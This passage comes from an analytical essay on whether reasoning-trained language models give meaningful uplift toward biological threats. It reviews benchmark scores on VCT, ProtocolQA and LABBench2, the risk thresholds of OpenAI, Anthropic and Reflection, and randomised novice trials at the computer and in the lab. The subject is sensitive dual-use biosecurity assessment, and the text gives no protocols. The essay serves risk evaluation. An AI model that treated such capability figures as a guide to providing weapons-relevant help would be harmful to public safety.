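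One possible explanation is the style of the answers. In *LABBench2*, a successor to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tell models to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. If OpenAI's marking penalises such lists, Astra may understand the procedures better than its ProtocolQA score implies. The two groups of experts also differed, and 12 people set the reference score for TroubleshootingBench.

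More realistic tasks tend to restore some of the difficulty that older tests have lost. Models have come close to the top score on several parts of LAB-Bench, but Laurent and colleagues found accuracy 26 to 46 points lower on the corresponding parts of LABBench2. The LABBench2 version of ProtocolQA uses longer procedures, and some questions require the model to find the error in a full document. The largest drops came on tasks that required finding the right source and then the right passage, figure or table in it, and the researchers conclude that better reasoning alone won't fix them.

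### Reasoning and non-reasoning models on VCT

The comparison most favourable to reasoning training is between two OpenAI models released in 2024. GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts on the VCT, and o1 outscored 89%. But undisclosed differences between the models make these results hard to interpret, as they did with the GPQA scores.

Google's models show a smaller difference over a longer period. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67% of the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released about a year later, outscored 81%. Newer training data could explain some or all of that improvement.

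Scores can be even closer between models from different developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was five months older and didn't use extended reasoning. That gap is about one standard error of the difference.

SecureBio points out that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had already passed the median expert virologist in February 2024. This is good evidence that expert-level scores don't require reasoning training. Reasoning training may still raise scores, since every model in the table that scores above 34% is a reasoning model. Models must have stored much of the knowledge before reasoning training was introduced, as the first premise of the transfer argument requires.

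Disclosing the training subjects would help only if the developer had excluded biology from training. Reflection's report lists both mathematics and science among the subjects of Beam's reinforcement learning, so Beam's VCT score can't be credited to mathematics and code either.

### Inference and facts that are seldom written down

Troubleshooting can depend as much on obscure facts as on inference. Basic yeast biology was enough to diagnose the stalled culture in the earlier example. But suppose the culture had stalled because a certain type of flask lid lets in too little air, a fact that older members of the laboratory know but nobody has published. A model could reason that the air supply might be the problem, but it couldn't work out which lids cause it by reasoning alone.

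SecureBio designed VCT to include such unpublished knowledge, which virologists pick up in laboratory meetings and hallway conversations. Its explanation of the results, however, implies that this knowledge was written down somewhere. Each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training text contains a great deal of such consensus, scattered across papers, patents and online forums. An individual expert has read or heard only part of it.

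This explanation fits the early success of models without reasoning training. If it is right, reasoning training might raise VCT scores mainly by improving recall. That would still count as transfer if the training was on mathematics and code.

TroubleshootingBench is better evidence of inference, because the model can't have read the exact procedure. Where scientists adapted a procedure from a publication, OpenAI required them to alter several steps significantly. A model can still recall general principles, such as what usually happens when a sample gets too warm, but it has to apply them to an unfamiliar case. Astra's score of 48.4% therefore suggests it can do more than repeat published advice. The experiment doesn't show how much of that ability came from reasoning training, because OpenAI reports no score for the same model without it.

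Recent gains on rare knowledge are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with open answers, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. Its gain on VCT was only about two points. World-Class Biology requires knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, which suggests that the newer model had stored or could recall more obscure facts. But it also requires models to interpret experimental findings and combine ideas from different fields, so better inference could have produced the same gain.

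Researchers could separate gaps in knowledge from failures of inference by giving a model the facts that each answer depends on and testing it again. Errors that the model then corrects were failures to store or recall those facts, while those that remain were mostly failures of inference, apart from mistakes in the answer key. SecureBio has noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the experts' answers, and it acknowledges that expert knowledge is becoming a less reliable standard for judging models.

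### How developers interpret the scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

OpenAI first applied the High rating in July 2025 as a precaution, and Astra's rating is also precautionary. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests in the table above. OpenAI says that laboratory trials with people might eventually change its conclusion. It is considering retiring two of those three tests because models may be reaching the top of the tests' useful range.

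Anthropic similarly divides its thresholds into CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

#### Known and novel weapons

The distinction between known and novel weapons roughly matches the earlier one between using published facts and discovering new ones. Models can therefore get better at answering questions about known threats without rewards based on experimental results. The lack of those rewards should limit models far more on novel threats, which would usually depend on facts that nobody has measured.

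OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold give some support to this view. Three of the four use unpublished laboratory data, so a model can't recall the answers. In one, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and predicts the rest. Astra's predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the results and GPT-5.6 Sol's for 30%, both below the threshold of 60%.

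On the test that OpenAI kept from earlier assessments, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, with a threshold of 0.600. On another test, the best version of Astra scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, with a threshold of 0.75. Astra also scored below the threshold on the fourth test. Although Astra is newer and generally more capable, it was clearly better on only one of the three tests where the scores can be compared.

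These results don't rule out that reasoning can help with new facts. OpenAI set the thresholds using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. The tasks also reward skill at fitting predictions to data, which a model could improve without getting better at biology. If a novel threat followed from published findings that nobody had combined, better inference would matter for novel threats as well as known ones.

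#### Different ratings for similar scores

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", even though Beam scored far above experts on VCT. Reflection's rating is based on whether releasing the model would materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models, so a high score changes little if other downloadable models already score as high. OpenAI's ratings are based on what a model can help a person do, whatever else is available. The two developers' ratings therefore can't be read as measurements of knowledge or compared as if they used the same scale.

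AI Frontiers raises a different concern, that some developers have begun to set thresholds based on expert performance so high that actual virologists would fall below them, although a virologist has enough skill to cause harm. Scoring below the top experts, as Astra does on ProtocolQA, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### The objection that the tests overstate practical ability

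Even an excellent troubleshooting score might be weak evidence of what a novice could do, because someone must attempt an experiment and notice the relevant signs of failure before they can ask a detailed question about what went wrong. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a person to the point where they would otherwise need an expert. It adds that VCT concentrates on the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

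The reply is a good argument that the questions matter, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. An expert wrote each VCT scenario and decided which observations to include, and the test also supplies the possible conclusions. A novice may leave out the detail that identifies the problem, or fail to notice when the model's advice is wrong. Carrying out good advice also takes manual skill. SecureBio itself says that VCT doesn't measure hazard as such, since it covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work.

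SecureBio's staff, who worked directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, judged that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because of weaknesses in its judgement and perspective. The staff were specialists using a version that didn't refuse requests, so their assessment provides little evidence about novices using the public version.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's recent work has moved from asking whether a model knows biology towards asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Virologists' forecasts can't answer the second question. After completing VCT, almost all the participants whom SecureBio asked expected a model as good as themselves to make them much more productive in the laboratory, yet none of them was using a language model in their work.

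## Trials with people, at the computer and in the laboratory

The fifth premise of the transfer argument is that more accurate answers let people accomplish more. Two trials published in February 2026 tested this with novices. In one, access to models raised participants' accuracy on biology questions answered at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. In the other, which involved eight weeks of laboratory work, access to models had no detectable effect on how many participants finished the main sequence of tasks.

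Both trials compared people who could use models to people who could use only the internet. Neither compared reasoning models to other models, so the results can't be attributed to training on mathematics and code.

### Novices answering questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered questions from six tests, including VCT. They alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with or without models.

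The novices had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those given access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy itself was therefore about three and a half times as high.

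| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average) |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

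All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the VCT gain, as it did the gap between models and experts, but the improvement is still large. If every question had six statements, the novices without models would have judged about 61% of statements correctly and those with models about 81%.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The conditions favoured the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. But time alone doesn't explain the result, since novices without models had the same 90 minutes on VCT and scored little better than guessing. A greater weakness is that the same ten people gave all the novices' answers on the six question tests.

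Models often did better alone than when novices used them. The clearest exception was on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard questions. However, a few participants found its questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Access to models made no clear difference on the long virology exercise. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key published paper. If so, much of the models' value elsewhere may have come from supplying published facts. Their analysis of participants' written responses suggests that models helped in another way, since major errors were corrected 37 percentage points more often with models. But the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and only about 15 people did the virology exercise.

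### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to have access to LLMs and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The novices worked on five tasks that model parts of a virology workflow with harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

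The primary endpoint is the main outcome that researchers choose in advance, so that they can't pick the most favourable one afterwards. Here it was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Four people with models and five without them succeeded at all three.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
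|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** | **0.24–2.62** |

Some of these percentages follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

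#### Why nine completions settle so little

Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's 6.6%.

The same people also tended to succeed at several tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, fewer than two people in the internet group would have completed all three tasks, but five did. A few unusually capable people, assigned to groups by chance, may have determined the result of the comparison.

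The confidence interval is wide enough to be compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that models help, but it does not rule out a benefit.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. With the low rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Such an effect would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial would need about 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting it, by the usual approximation.

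#### The estimate from all five tasks

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that access gives any benefit.

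This estimate is more informative than the primary endpoint but less rigorous, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. It also extrapolates from only five tasks. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The group with models also made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. These steps aren't independent, since someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest benefit.

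The trial is better at ruling out very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial to twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That link is opinion, but both the primary result and the pooled estimate make a fivefold effect unlikely for mid-2025 models used by novices like those in the trial.

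### Explanations for the gap

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The results are consistent with this, but the headline figures exaggerate the difference because the computer trial's 4.16 is an odds ratio and the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. The cell culture results, for example, give an odds ratio of 1.79 but a ratio of success rates of 1.25. Expressed as ratios of success rates, the two headline figures are roughly 3.5 at the computer and 1.4 in the laboratory.

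#### Manual skill

Text can describe how to handle cells, but reading it does not give someone the manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Experienced scientists report something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

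Manual skill can't be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Models also helped most clearly with this task. They gave no measurable help with molecular cloning, although part of that task can be done entirely at a computer.

#### Plausible but wrong advice

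*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a new analysis of the cloning task by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so almost four in five appeared to have failed at the hands-on work.

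Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones.

| What happened in the group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
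| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. More people failed because of the plan than while carrying out a workable one. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that models had often given incorrect advice.

The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who recognised the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work, and those who started with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. The reanalysis still weakens the inference that the models' information was already good enough and that the novices failed only because they lacked practical skill.

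Hong and colleagues found that people with models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

#### How people used the models

Novices in the computer trial could give a model an expert-written question unchanged, while those in the laboratory had to write their own questions. About 40% of the laboratory participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, even though some problems are easier to show in a picture than to describe in words.

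Poor use of models also held people back in the trials at the computer, where models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues report that about 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the output, but checking does little to help someone who can't recognise the better answer. The percentages fit a total of 77, not the 57 people recruited, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

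In the laboratory, participants who exchanged more text with models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is imprecise and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Between weeks two and eight, participants who had access to models came to find them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

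#### Model age

Participants in both trials had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group also received GPT-5 for the last two weeks or so. Because the models were of the same generation, their age doesn't explain why the two trials differ. Model age does matter for whether a laboratory trial would give the same result now.

### Evidence on 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Developers release new models faster than such trials can be run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial's cost is comparable to that of major biology tests, which METR estimates at $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

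Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Better advice should help people who failed because of a bad plan, but the 17 who failed with a workable plan would still need better technique or troubleshooting.

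Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tested them on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each model received the records available at the time and chose the next step, and the researchers compared its choice with the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

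The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues concluded from the models' responses to one-sentence hints that they already had the necessary knowledge. Their failure to use it resembles the failures of recall in the experiments on factual questions. The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. A laboratory's actual decision also may not have been the only good one.

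Interpreting raw results may also be harder than existing tests suggest. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on routine experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from figures selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day.

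### Laboratory results as input to a model

A model trained without rewards from experiments can still receive experimental results when someone uses it. For example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein that researchers use as a standard. The laboratory made the protein in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round.

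Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost fell to $422 per gram, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. This was 40% below the previous record of $698, which researchers at Northwestern University published in August 2025. The yield rose by 27%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from GPT-5's use of the results. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the biggest jump came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. The team improved two of the biological materials at the same time. People had also chosen the problem, the quantity to optimise and the limits on the experiments. As of June 2026, the study had not been peer reviewed, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching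 AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). A clearer test would compare GPT-5 with ordinary optimisation software given the same robots, materials and number of experiments.

Despite these reservations, the project shows how a model can work with facts that were in neither its training data nor the literature. GPT-5 received the measurements as input, so it could use them without being retrained. This weakens the argument that models trained without laboratory feedback are limited to what biologists have already published. Experiments are still needed, and for this project someone had to build and supply a laboratory that could run tens of thousands of them.

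The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could also give experimental results to a model and try again as often as time allowed. They received much poorer feedback than GPT-5, which received thousands of measurements of a quantity that specialists had chosen.
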